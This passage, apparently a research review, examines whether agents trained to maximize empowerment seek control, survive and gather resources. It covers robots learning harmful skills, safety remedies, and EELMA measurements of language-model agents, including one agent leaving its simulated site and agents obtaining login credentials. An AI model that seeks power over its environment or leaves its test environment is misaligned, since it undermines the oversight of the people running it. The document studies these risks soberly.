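4. The skills learn to reach states that make their codes easier to identify.
5. The program averages the scores that eight random skills can expect from a given state. The empowerment-seeking policy earns this average as its reward for being there.

The classifier is *contrastive*, which means that it learns by picking the real code out of a batch of alternatives. Each code is a direction rather than an item on a list, and the classifier's raw score for a code z is

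f = z · [ φ(later state) − φ(start state) ] / 0.1

where φ is a neural network that gives every state a position on an internal map. A skill therefore scores well by travelling a long way across the map in its own direction.

To turn raw scores into a lower bound on empowerment, the program has to subtract the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over 1,024 codes. Ji and colleagues found that this correction discourages exploration, so they left it out for the first 30% of training, phased it in over the next 50% and applied it fully in the last 20%. Early in training, the empowerment-seeking policy's reward therefore depends more on how far the skills travel across the map than on how many of them an observer could tell apart. The corrected score can't exceed 10 bits, because the classifier chooses among 1,024 codes.

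The estimate also depends on which skills the agent has already learned. An empowerment-seeking policy that relies on this estimate will favor a place where the current skills work over one where the agent could learn better skills. Both policies therefore share an episode, so that the agent practices its skills in the places the empowerment-seeking policy finds. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately from the same start state, the empowerment-seeking policy no longer reached the good positions consistently.

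### The arena, the ball and the blocks

Two of the three robot settings use a four-legged robot, called an ant, in a walled arena with a ball. The third uses a gripper and three cubes.

| Setting | Control measured over | What the empowerment-seeking policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 features of the state | Walks to the middle of the arena and stays | Walk off in different directions |
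| Ant with ball | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Gripper | Positions of the cubes | Moves behind the cubes and waits | Knock them in different directions |
| Crafter | The 12 items in the inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Build, mine, craft and fight |

Each result comes from five training runs with different random seeds. The ant trained for 500 million steps in each of its settings and the gripper for 100 million. The gripper is the clearest case of an agent moving to a position of influence. It starts far from the cubes, which sit in a corner, and learns to go to them and leave them alone until a skill takes over.

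The ant's results are somewhat harder to interpret. In the first setting, the ball was only 1.5 metres beyond the middle of a 576-square-metre arena. The ant might have gone to the middle partly to be near the ball, since control over it also counted. In the second setting, the ant started most of the way to the ball, so it had little distance to cover.

Ji and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, VIM and LatentGCE, which estimate empowerment over fixed sequences of actions. Neither brought the ant to the middle of the arena. The ant trained with LatentGCE sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where the ant would have less control over it. Agents trained with either method disturbed the cubes but did not stay beside them.

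These comparisons probably overstate the new method's advantage. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for the earlier methods themselves because no complete public version existed. VIM was unstable, ran with only three seeds and looked 30 steps ahead, while LatentGCE looked 100 steps ahead. In a check on two simpler problems, LatentGCE correctly found the most empowered positions and VIM did not.

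Ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, show how badly the empowerment estimate can mislead. Ji and colleagues replaced the map-based classifier with a more flexible one and ran three seeds. In the first ant setting, the flexible classifier gave a higher estimate of empowerment even though the ant behaved worse. In the second, the skills barely moved the ball, which visited 280 of the arena's one-metre tiles instead of 539. A flexible classifier can learn to recognize skills from tiny differences in the robot's posture, so the skills don't have to do anything substantial. The robot arm with a thousand distinguishable positions inside a millimetre has the same problem. To limit it, Ji and colleagues added random noise to the robot states used to train the classifier.

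### Achievements in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each game starts on a new map, where the agent has to eat, drink and sleep, and faces zombies and skeletons. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. Ji and colleagues used these only to evaluate their agents.

Their agents unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode after a billion steps of training, averaged over five seeds with 128 new maps each. Ji and colleagues put the best earlier result for an intrinsic reward, one that ignores the game's own goals, at about 5.5 achievements. That result comes from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), whose method beat three older curiosity methods in the same game.

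The two figures are not quite comparable. To train its classifier, the new method copies the state where a skill starts and simulates extra skills from there, which adds 0.9 simulated steps for every step that Ji and colleagues count. Their full runs also lasted two billion steps rather than one billion.

Other methods without access to the achievements have done much better. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) describes a system that writes small programs to reward particular skills. The system averaged a 67% success rate across the 22 achievements, or nearly 15 per episode. But it could read the game's source code, so it had far more information about what the game allowed.

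In Ji and colleagues' experiments, more achievements did not always mean more empowerment. The agents unlocked more than nine achievements when the correction to the classifier's score was off throughout training, but their reward was no longer a lower bound on empowerment. They unlocked far fewer when the correction was fully on from the start. With another version of the classifier, the agents unlocked many achievements even though its empowerment estimates collapsed. The achievements show that the method explores the game well, but they are weak evidence that the agents are maximizing empowerment.

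The count also covers both policies. In one episode that Ji and colleagues show in detail, the empowerment-seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword in its 100 steps. Starting from that point, the agent used various skills to sleep, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace and defeat an enemy. These later achievements show what the agent could do from there, but they don't show that it would have done those things to gain more control.

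### Gathering, building and fighting

In the example episodes, the empowerment-seeking policy picks up varied materials, such as wood and saplings, while its estimated empowerment rises. This fits the prediction that agents gather resources when doing so gives them more options. The crafting table is an especially good example, because the agent uses up wood to build it and can then make tools it couldn't make before.

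The most striking behaviour is what Ji and colleagues describe as building a house for defence. They report that early in training, their agents learned to surround themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. The main example comes from one seed, but they also show selected images of building from the other four. Building therefore seems repeatable, although the images don't show how often it happens.

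It is less clear why the agents build. Ji and colleagues list house-building among the skills the agent runs after it has gathered materials. Placing a plant or a table removes something from the inventory, so placing objects can make a skill recognizable whether or not the objects keep enemies out. One could test whether the agents build for protection by removing the enemies and seeing whether the agents still build. If "early in training" means the first 30%, the correction was also still off, and the reward was not yet a bound on empowerment.

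The agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, as one would expect if death leaves them with no empowerment. Ji and colleagues contrast them with an agent that earns 1 point for every step it stays alive, which learned to survive but did not learn more complex crafting. They give no numbers for this comparison, but the difference makes sense because an agent in Crafter must stay alive to have any control, and tools then give it more.

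Killing a zombie is also very different from resisting human control. In these experiments, nobody could switch the agent off during an episode, and the agent had no competition for wood. The enemies are part of the game and attack whatever the agent is trying to do. The agent also couldn't influence the reset at the end of each episode. The results therefore support the predictions about survival and resources in their mildest form, where survival means avoiding hazards and resources are free to take.

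No one seems to have independently replicated or rebutted these results yet. Ji and colleagues have released their code, which should make the results easier to check.

### Choosing what counts as control

Before training an agent for control, its designers have to choose which variables it should control. This choice can greatly affect its behavior. The ant went to the middle of the arena when it was trained to control all 42 features, and to the ball when it was trained to control only the ball.

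In Crafter, the agent observes 1,345 features, but Ji and colleagues measured its control over only 12 of them, the items in its inventory. This partly builds gathering into the objective, because an agent can hardly affect its inventory in many distinguishable ways without adding items to it. The experiment still shows that the agent learned how to get the items and which ones open up further options. It can't show whether an agent with a broader notion of control would seek possessions.

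The choice also favours the achievements used to evaluate the agents. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists twelve that involve obtaining one of six materials or making one of six tools, and four that involve placing something the agent has gathered or built from its materials. Only the other six, such as drinking, sleeping and defeating a zombie, leave the inventory unchanged.

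Ji and colleagues deliberately left out health, hunger and thirst. They explain that the agent would otherwise learn precise control over these values, including skills that lower its own health. An agent that injures itself to produce a distinctive effect would be a clear example of the dangerous skills described in the third prediction.

Because the classifier's input leaves out health, dying in Crafter also doesn't make a skill distinctive, as entering the terminal state did in the four-state world. Death produces no new kind of inventory, and it stops the skill from collecting further reward. Staying alive therefore benefits both the skills and the empowerment-seeking policy. If the classifier's input included the agent's health and the episode continued after death, the two might behave in opposite ways, as the theory predicts.

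Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, measured the empowerment of adults, children and trained agents in the same game, Crafter. They counted a different set of effects: changes to the inventory, changes to whatever the player was facing, and any increase in health, food, water or energy. Recovering from an injury therefore counts as an effect, but getting injured does not.

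In the study, people with higher empowerment also unlocked more achievements. This link may come partly from how empowerment was measured. The measure adds up empowerment over all the states a player has visited and gives little weight to actions the player hasn't tried, so someone who explores more will tend to score higher whether or not they are seeking control.

An agent might learn which variables matter. According to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, agents that maximize empowerment learn internal descriptions of the world that ignore features irrelevant to control. Designers could then avoid having to exclude variables like the time of day in Crafter themselves. The agent's health would still be included, because the agent can affect it.

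An agent trained for control could also fixate on something trivial that it controls very well. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, gives the example of a switch with many settings. It suggests that limited resources would counteract this, since an agent that has to find energy can't spend all its time at the switch. In Crafter, an agent that only rearranges its inventory will eventually starve. The survival behaviour may therefore be due as much to the game's rules as to the objective.

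### Accruing and spending empowerment

Ji and colleagues observe that the empowerment-seeking policy "accrues" empowerment and the skills "spend" it. In their example episodes, estimated empowerment rises as the ant approaches the ball. Once a skill has kicked the ball away, the ant has fewer ways to affect it. Similarly, the agent can make a piece of wood into a table or a tool, but not both.

In this experiment, a single agent first accumulates control and then uses it. An agent with an ordinary goal also collects options and then uses one, but it decides for itself when it has enough. Here, the experimenters switch from one policy to the other after 100 steps. Without the switch, the gripper would presumably keep waiting beside the cubes.

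The pattern is only a tendency, because the objective doesn't require a skill to leave the agent with less control than before. Making a pickaxe, for example, uses up wood but lets the agent mine stone, which could raise its empowerment. The illustrations of accruing and spending also come from only one seed and four skills in each setting.

Designers could use the skills without the policy that accumulates control. Such an agent would still have the dispositions that training built into its skills, which in Crafter include gathering and fighting.

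### Curious agents also avoid death

Agents can learn to survive without any reward for control. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 games and simulations and rewarded them for *curiosity*, defined as the error in their predictions of what would happen next. The agents never saw the game score, but those using one version of the method outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the 48 Atari games.

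Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that tells an agent an episode has ended, because they were concerned that it reveals too much about the game. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to smash bricks, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive can reach a high score without knowing anything else about its task. With the signal removed, death is just another event that returns the agent to the start.

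Even so, the agents learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death sends the agent back to a part of the game it has seen many times and can predict well, so dying earns it little curiosity reward. In Breakout, dying also replaces a complicated pattern of remaining bricks with the familiar full wall.

This kind of survival depends on what happens after death. A curious agent has less reason to avoid dying if it reappears somewhere new, as in Crafter, where every episode has a different map. An agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to stay alive on any map if it treats death as the permanent end of its control. If its training also counted rewards earned after the reset, it would lose only the time needed to rebuild its inventory when it died.

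*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) reports that curious agents explored more when rewards after a death still counted toward their total. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents with no access to the score found more rooms under this setup. The paper compares this to a person attempting a difficult jump to reach a secret room. The player might become too cautious if a failed jump ended all future reward, but a player who fails only has to replay the beginning.

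The same agents also fetched keys, because the doors they opened led to new rooms. So an agent can gather resources for novelty as well as control, and the gathering alone doesn't show which objective it was trained on. Mohamed and colleagues' method, which Ji and colleagues used for comparison in Crafter, rewards an agent for reaching situations with unpredictable futures, while empowerment is high only if the agent's choices make the future predictable. Agents trained on either reward gather materials and make things, probably because tools lead to futures that are both more varied and easier to influence. Lidayan and colleagues likewise found that an agent rewarded for novelty scored higher on empowerment than the children in their study.

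The two objectives differ more clearly in how agents behave around danger. Once the agents in the 2018 study had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often began what the paper calls "dancing with skulls". They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The paper suggests that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and the agent has rarely experienced them.

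Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared the objectives in a grid world with deadly lava and slippery ice. They gave each agent 10,000 steps and repeated the test five times. The agent that sought information explored the most but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, but only because it never left its starting position.

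That agent looked just one step ahead and had to learn from experience how the world worked, so it had no reason to visit unexplored places. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and avoided the lava and ice once it had learned that it couldn't control what happened there. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested an agent that learned its own representation of the world from images. When it sought only empowerment, it explored its starting room but never got through the narrow exit, which was lined with walls and lava.

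## Studies of unsafe and destructive skills

The third prediction was that agents trained for control learn dangerous skills. Ji and colleagues avoided the issue in Crafter by leaving health out of what their agents learned to control. Most of the evidence comes from roboticists who want robots to learn useful skills without rewards. They found that the robots also learned to roll over, strain their joints and knock objects out of reach. Nearly all of these researchers were proposing a remedy, so they had a reason to choose settings where agents behave badly without it.

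### Distinct, distant and difficult changes

The methods that roboticists call "unsupervised skill discovery" maximize different things. Skill learning maximizes mutual information, which doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a robot arm has two skills, one that pushes a cube a centimetre to the left and one that pushes it a centimetre to the right. An observer who sees where the cube ends up knows which skill ran, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the skills instead sweep the cube off opposite sides of the table, half a metre away, the mutual information is still 1 bit. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that mutual information objectives usually favour static skills over dynamic ones.

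Their alternative, LSD, rewards distance. It uses the same kind of internal map φ as Ji and colleagues' classifier, with each skill code z as a direction on the map, and maximizes the average of

z · [ φ(last state) − φ(first state) ], subject to |φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ |x − y|

The condition stops the network from stretching the map, so a skill can score well only by changing the state a lot in its own direction. If only the cube's position counts, sweeping the cube off the table can score up to fifty times as much as nudging it. A later method, METRA, measures distance by the number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another.

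*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* describes a method that rewards an agent more for changes its current skills are unlikely to produce. In a simulated kitchen, the agent first learned to open a sliding cabinet. The reward for doing so then fell, and the agent went on to lift a kettle and open a microwave. It learned an average of 10 out of 13 kitchen tasks, compared with 2 for LSD and 4 for DIAYN, the mutual information method from *Diversity is All You Need*. The experiments did not measure harm, but some hard-to-achieve changes in a real kitchen would be harmful.

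### What agents learn when nothing forbids harm

Emukpere, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the best side-by-side comparison in *SLIM*, using a simulated robot arm at a table with a five-centimetre cube on it. They ran 100 random skills from each method and plotted the cube's path. Skills trained with LSD often knocked the cube off the table, while skills trained with DIAYN hardly touched it. Their own method combines LSD's reward with a bonus for reaching towards the cube and a penalty for unsafe states. When they removed the penalty, the arm learned to over-extend to get more of the distance reward.

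In *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues simulated a two-armed robot handling a box and counted unsafe episodes. An episode was unsafe if at any moment a joint came too close to its limit or turned too fast, a hand moved too fast, the robot met a force of 100 newtons or more, or the box left the robot's reach. Without safety constraints, the robot constantly pushed the box out of reach and used excessive force. When a controller used these skills for three later tasks, almost every episode was unsafe. One brief violation made an episode unsafe, so the count doesn't measure how serious the violations were. The paper states its objective as mutual information, but its experiments use the reward from LSD.

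In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested METRA on simulated running robots. The four-legged robot mostly learned to move by rolling, which could damage a real machine. In another test, they declared the left half of the floor hazardous, to represent places such as pits or private property. METRA's skills spread over both halves.

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) started an agent in the centre of a circular room with four hazardous areas. LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards. The agent observed only its own coordinates and could move freely through the hazards, so it could not distinguish them from the rest of the floor. This paper, too, writes its objective as mutual information but maximizes distance.

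| Study | Setting | What the objective rewards | Unsafe behaviour without a remedy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emukpere and colleagues | Robot arm and cube | Distance (LSD) | Knocks the cube off the table | "Frequently", judging by plotted paths |
| Emukpere and colleagues | Robot arm and cube | Mutual information (DIAYN) | Hardly touches the cube | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Two-armed robot and box | Distance (LSD) | Pushes the box out of reach, uses excessive force | Almost every episode in later tasks |
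| Kim and colleagues | Running robots | Steps between states (METRA) | Rolls, enters the hazardous half | None given |
| Hussonnois and colleagues | Circular room with hazards | Distance (LSD) | Crosses the hazards | Average hazard cost of 12.0 in a later task |

In the later task in the circular room, a controller had to reach random goals by choosing among the skills. The average hazard cost was 23.9 with DIAYN's skills, twice as high as with LSD's. But the controller reached only 24% of its goals with DIAYN's skills, compared with 99.5% with LSD's, so it may have spent more time wandering through hazards. The higher cost therefore doesn't show that mutual information produces more dangerous skills.

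An agent can also have a low rate of unsafe behavior only because it has learned very little. In a more realistic room with hazards, a simulated car, a dog-like robot and an ant trained with LSD did not learn to move around much, so they incurred few safety penalties.

There is less evidence about mutual information itself, and it is mixed. In the original DIAYN experiments, the half-cheetah learned to flip and fall over. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* tested DIAYN on a half-cheetah and an ant, and both learned only to hold different poses. In the video study by Kim and colleagues, agents trained with two methods that combined a mutual information reward with a signal from the videos mostly stood still. Skill learning can therefore produce falls, but none of these studies measured how often.

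### Forbidding harms that designers can list

If designers can say which states are unsafe, they can train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the risk of reaching one. The two-armed robot's critic learns a number Q for each state and action:

Q = 1 if the state is unsafe; otherwise Q = γ × average Q at the next step

If γ is 0.99, a collision certain to happen in ten steps gives a Q of 0.90. Training then maximizes the skill reward minus λ × (Q − ε), where ε is the risk the designers will accept. The program raises λ while the estimated risk is above ε and lowers it otherwise.

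With this constraint, more than 90% of episodes were safe, even when they ran longer than those in training, though the unsafe share grew with episode length. Kim and colleagues found no clear trade-off between safety and the skill reward, and the robot learned later tasks faster with the constrained skills than with the unconstrained ones. They suggest that the constraint helped by leaving fewer actions to search through.

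Emukpere and colleagues found that adding only a safety penalty to LSD stopped the arm from knocking the cube off the table, but the arm then moved the cube in fewer ways. It pushed the cube but never learned to lift it, although LSD had not learned to lift it without the penalty either.

The full method trains a separate critic for each of its three rewards and puts the critics' outputs on the same scale before adding them, so that no reward dominates. With this method, the arm learned to grasp and lift the cube in many directions while staying safe. Training a single critic on the sum of the same three rewards produced less diverse skills. Some of the diversity that seems to be lost to safety may therefore be lost because of how a method combines its rewards.

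In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a real four-legged robot with URSA, a "quality-diversity" method. Such methods build a collection of skills that differ as much as possible while each performs well on a task. The task was to move forward, so the robot did not learn from control alone. It collected five hours of experience and practised in a learned model of the world.

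To prevent falls, the designers scored how upright the robot was and treated any score above 0.7 as safe. URSA never adds a posture below that threshold to the collection from which it draws target skills. It also trains a critic to keep the expected total of (0.7 − score) at or below zero. But time upright can offset time fallen over. Ignoring the discount, a robot that scores 1 on half its steps and 0.4 on the other half meets this constraint exactly. The researchers used a stricter version, which does not allow such offsets, when training the robot to move at particular speeds.

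URSA still learned varied skills under the constraint. In simulation, its skills covered four times as wide a range of joint angles as the skills of the two comparison methods. The results don't show how much harm the constraint prevented, because Grillotti and colleagues don't report the number of falls and did not compare URSA with a version without the constraint. People still had to carry the robot back whenever it left its training area.

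### Learning from people what to avoid

Designers can't list every harm in advance, so some researchers have tried to learn from people's judgements instead. *Do's and Don'ts* trains a classifier on videos of good and bad behaviour. Given two successive moments, the classifier outputs a number near 1 if they look like part of a good video and near 0 if they look like part of a bad one. The program multiplies METRA's reward by this number, so the agent gets almost no reward for travelling in a way that resembles the bad videos.

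With this remedy, the four-legged robot ran upright instead of rolling, and it covered more ground than before. When the videos marked the left half of the floor as bad, the agent stayed out of it and explored the right half. The robot took much longer to learn to run when Kim and colleagues kept the multiplier from falling below 0.5, so that bad behaviour still earned half the reward.

The abstract says the method needs fewer than eight videos, but the standard setting uses exactly eight, four of each kind. One of each was enough for the robot to learn to run in several directions. The method relies on more supervision than these few videos, because the good ones came from agents that had already trained for more than two million steps with a task reward. The kitchen experiment used a whole dataset of demonstrations.

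Multiplication also limits how strongly the method can discourage harm. Since the multiplier is never negative, the agent can lose at most the reward it would have earned for a bad step. A narrow pit in a skill's path would therefore only weakly deter the agent, however deep it was, unless falling in also made the agent lose later rewards. The experiments don't test this, because the agent could walk in and out of the hazardous half.

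*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* learns from comparisons. A person sees two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and a network learns a reward that accounts for the choices. The agent's total reward is

r = α × (learned preference reward) + (distance reward)

where the *alignment weight* α sets how much the preferences count. In most of the experiments, a formula stood in for the person. In the circular room, it favoured travelling far from the start and subtracted a point for every step in a hazard.

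With these skills, the controller's hazard cost fell from 12.0 to 6.7, and it still reached 98.5% of its goals. A competing method that put the preferences first and diversity second lowered it to 3.9 but reached only 69% of its goals. Raising α also made the agent explore less of the room. With only 40 comparisons, the method did about as well as LSD on the preferences. It also can't prevent harm at the start of training, because the agent follows the distance reward alone for its first 30,000 steps, before anyone gives feedback.

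A second set of experiments used a room with a box in the middle. The simulated person preferred the box to travel as far as possible, so pushing it counted as aligned behaviour. With all five robots, the method moved the box around more of the room than LSD did. The result shows that feedback can direct an agent toward an object, but it doesn't measure safety.

Hussonnois and colleagues report that a negative α can produce skills "contrary to human value", and they recommend keeping α positive. They give no data for this, but it follows from the formula, because a negative α rewards the agent for doing what people disliked. The resulting skills are not necessarily dangerous. In the circular room, a negative α would reward entering hazards, but it would also reward staying near the start and moving slowly. In the room with the box, it would discourage the agent from moving the box far.

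Anyone misusing the method this way would probably have to retrain the agent. One version lets the user choose α after training, but it did not work for values outside the training range of 0 to 1.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) replaced comparisons with labels. A person watches a clip and either names the behaviour, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. The method divides the skill codes equally among the named behaviours and rewards each skill for resembling its assigned behaviour. It also maximizes mutual information and a reward for visiting varied states.

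The labels show that such agents rarely do what people want. When the researchers chose clips at random, only 15% of those from a four-legged robot and 2% of those from a one-legged hopper showed a relevant behaviour. Choosing clips with the help of a classifier raised the share above half for every robot. These labels don't measure safety, though. An irrelevant behaviour can be harmless, and the researchers counted backflips as relevant, while *Do's and Don'ts* treats flipping as a hazard. The method also gives up some diversity, because it learns only behaviours that people can recognize and name.

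The researchers also labelled clips from a navigation task themselves, and their labels differed from the simulated ones 30% of the time. One reason was that the simulation rejected paths that ended just outside a target region, while people often accepted them. The method still worked, but accepting such paths would matter more if the boundary were the edge of a pit.

### Indifference or attraction?

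There are two simple explanations for why agents learn harmful skills. The objective may contain nothing about harm, so a fall counts as one more distinguishable outcome. Or the objective may reward large or hard-to-achieve changes, as harmful ones often are.

Indifference to hazards is enough to explain why the agents enter the hazard zones. METRA and LSD would have learned the same skills if the researchers had drawn the hazards elsewhere on the same floor. The distance reward "encourages crossing unsafe regions", as Hussonnois and colleagues write, but it encourages crossing safe regions just as much.

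Mutual information doesn't depend on whether an outcome is harmful, but maximizing it can still produce harmful skills. An ideal set of skills visits every outcome the agent can reach, as it did in the four-state world, so some skills lead to whatever harmful outcomes are within reach. These outcomes have no advantage over harmless ones that are equally easy to recognize.

Attraction better explains the falling cube and the over-extended arm. LSD and DIAYN used the same table, but only LSD, which rewards distance, often pushed the cube over the edge. The comparison isn't decisive, because DIAYN hardly moved the cube at all. A fairer comparison would use two methods that had both learned to push it.

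The rolling robot fits the attraction explanation less well. Once it was given the videos, it ran upright and covered more ground, so an ideal distance-maximizing agent would presumably have run too. METRA probably produced rolling because it was easier to learn and the reward didn't penalize it.

Varying the height of the table could separate the two explanations. If attraction is the cause, LSD should knock the cube off more often from a higher table. If the agent is merely indifferent, the height should make no difference as long as the fall remains recognizable. A raised rim around the table would test for attraction to difficulty, because it should make pushing the cube over the edge more rewarding for a method that seeks hard-to-achieve changes, at least until the agent learns to do it reliably.

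Neither explanation involves power-seeking, and some of these behaviours are evidence against it. Once the cube is on the floor or the box is out of reach, the robot can no longer do anything with it. An agent trying to accumulate control would keep such objects close, as Ji and colleagues' gripper did when it stayed beside its cubes. Entering the hazard zones is little evidence either way, because it neither removed options nor added lasting ones.

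Researchers could test for power-seeking by no longer putting the cube back after each episode. An agent that seeks control should then keep the cube away from the edge, or retrieve it if it can. An agent that is indifferent or attracted to large changes should keep knocking it off, if its training counts rewards only until the skill code changes.

Caution alone could also explain why an agent protects the cube, so a second test should use a harmful act that gives the agent more options. Suppose a robot can break into either of two identical glass cabinets, one full of tools and the other empty, and the episode ends as soon as the glass breaks. The two break-ins are equally recognizable and difficult, and they change the world by the same amount. None of the three training objectives would reward choosing one cabinet over the other, but an empowerment-seeking policy would choose the one with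 the tools.

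## Measurements of control in language-model agents

Language-model agents browse websites or run commands by producing text. Nobody trained them to gain control, but researchers can still measure how much control they have. *EELMA* (2025), a project page from the AI safety research programme MATS, presents such a measurement as a response to the worry that these agents might seek power. The published version, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), proposes it mainly as a way to evaluate capability without writing a test for every task.

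### How EELMA works

EELMA estimates effective empowerment, the control an agent actually exercises, from logs of its behaviour. It looks at single actions rather than skills, a quantity that *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) calls "action empowerment":

Effective empowerment = average of log₂ [ P(s₊ | s, a) / P(s₊ | s) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action and s₊ is a later state, sampled with the usual discount. The score is high if knowing the action makes the later state much easier to predict.

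In a log, every state and action is a piece of text. Counting how often each result follows each action works badly, because two descriptions of the same position would count as different states. EELMA uses a pretrained language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When Song and colleagues randomly rephrased the descriptions of a grid world, the typical error was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 for EELMA. Their results for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about stacking disks, are hard to reconcile. They report a typical error of 0.13 bits for EELMA after rephrasing, but also an average estimate of 0.03 bits when the direct value is 0.30, a gap of 0.27.

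EELMA then trains two contrastive predictors to identify the real later state. One takes only the current state as input, and the other also takes the action. Suppose an agent in a hallway goes left or right equally often, and the left room makes up a quarter of all later states in the logs. After a left turn, the predictor that uses the action gives the left room a score of log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits. The other gives it log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels out how common the left room is and leaves 1 bit, the information in the agent's choice.

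Each predictor's training objective is a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound. EELMA can therefore overestimate control, or give a negative estimate even though the true value can't be below zero.

Song and colleagues checked the estimates against values obtained by counting transitions in three small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi. The rank correlation across states was between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest, and one that could move the boxes scored highest.

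The score also depends on how well the agent uses its options. When Song and colleagues stopped telling agents to reason step by step, the average score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The agents had as many options as before, so potential empowerment was unchanged.

An agent's effective empowerment can be low just because it has a clear goal. In an example that *Active Inference* (2026) takes from Polani, a footballer in front of an open goal has only one option worth taking. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their agents many different goals and hiding them from EELMA, so that the goals serve as skill codes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that when an agent pursues its goal deterministically, its actions carry information only about which goal it has. With N goals, such an agent can't score more than log₂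 N bits, so EELMA partly measures the variety of the tasks people assign.

### Control and success on websites

Song and colleagues applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. All four are old, and the three OpenAI models completed only 5% to 17% of their tasks, depending on the site.

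| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11% of tasks, 0.42 bits | 14%, 0.51 bits | 12%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 5%, 0.42 bits | 14%, 0.71 bits | 17%, 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | 9%, 0.36 bits | 15%, 0.46 bits | 17%, 0.36 bits |
| Shopping | 16%, 0.50 bits | 13%, 0.69 bits | 15%, 0.55 bits |

The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on every site except Shopping. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only four models. Four untied pairs cannot give a rank correlation strictly between 0.8 and 1, so Song and colleagues presumably counted repeated estimates for the same model as separate points.

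The result also depends on the definition of reward, which was discounted so that slower successes counted for less. GPT-4o had the most empowerment on all four sites but the highest success rate only on GitLab. On Reddit, o3 completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini but had slightly less empowerment.

When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation fell to 0.39. A correlation that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Simple measures of variety, such as how many different pages an agent visited, still did worse, reaching at most 0.16. Part of the drop probably comes from differences between the sites. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, scored 0.36 bits in shop administration and 0.50 in Shopping, so comparing scores from different sites is a poor way to judge which agent is more capable.

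In the shopping task, agents' control over the site had almost no relationship to how well they performed. Song and colleagues suggest this is because the agents could move around the site easily but had trouble reasoning about prices.

### High scores from confusion

On a simulated copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly, but its estimated empowerment was about the same as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the simulated site, mostly for the real Reddit. Those visits led to many different pages unrelated to its task, which raised the empowerment estimate. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking" but attribute it to the model confusing the copy with the real site. An agent trying to escape its test environment might produce a similar log.

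Something similar happened on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests with software tools. In the airline part, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 bits for the smallest of three Qwen models to 0.74 for the largest, and so did reward. In the retail part, where the models completed only 3% to 7% of tasks, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, and each kind of mistake produced its own error message.

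This counts as control under the formula because the action determines the message, but it is as trivial as the robot arm's choice among positions within a millimetre.

### The login study

Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect an agent gaining access to more resources. WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically, but the researchers switched this off for the shop administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before it could do its task.

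GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs (75%) when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory it failed on all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182 of its runs. EELMA scored each entry that GPT-4o typed. With scores averaged within each run first, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094. The difference was clear for passwords (0.154 against −0.112) but not statistically significant for usernames, only 22 of which were invalid. Song and colleagues suggest that the password matters more because a correct username is useless without it.

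The negative scores are estimation errors. EELMA still identified logging in as the step that opened up the rest of the site, although there was no reward for it and nobody had labelled it as important. A monitoring system could use such scores to choose which actions a person should review.

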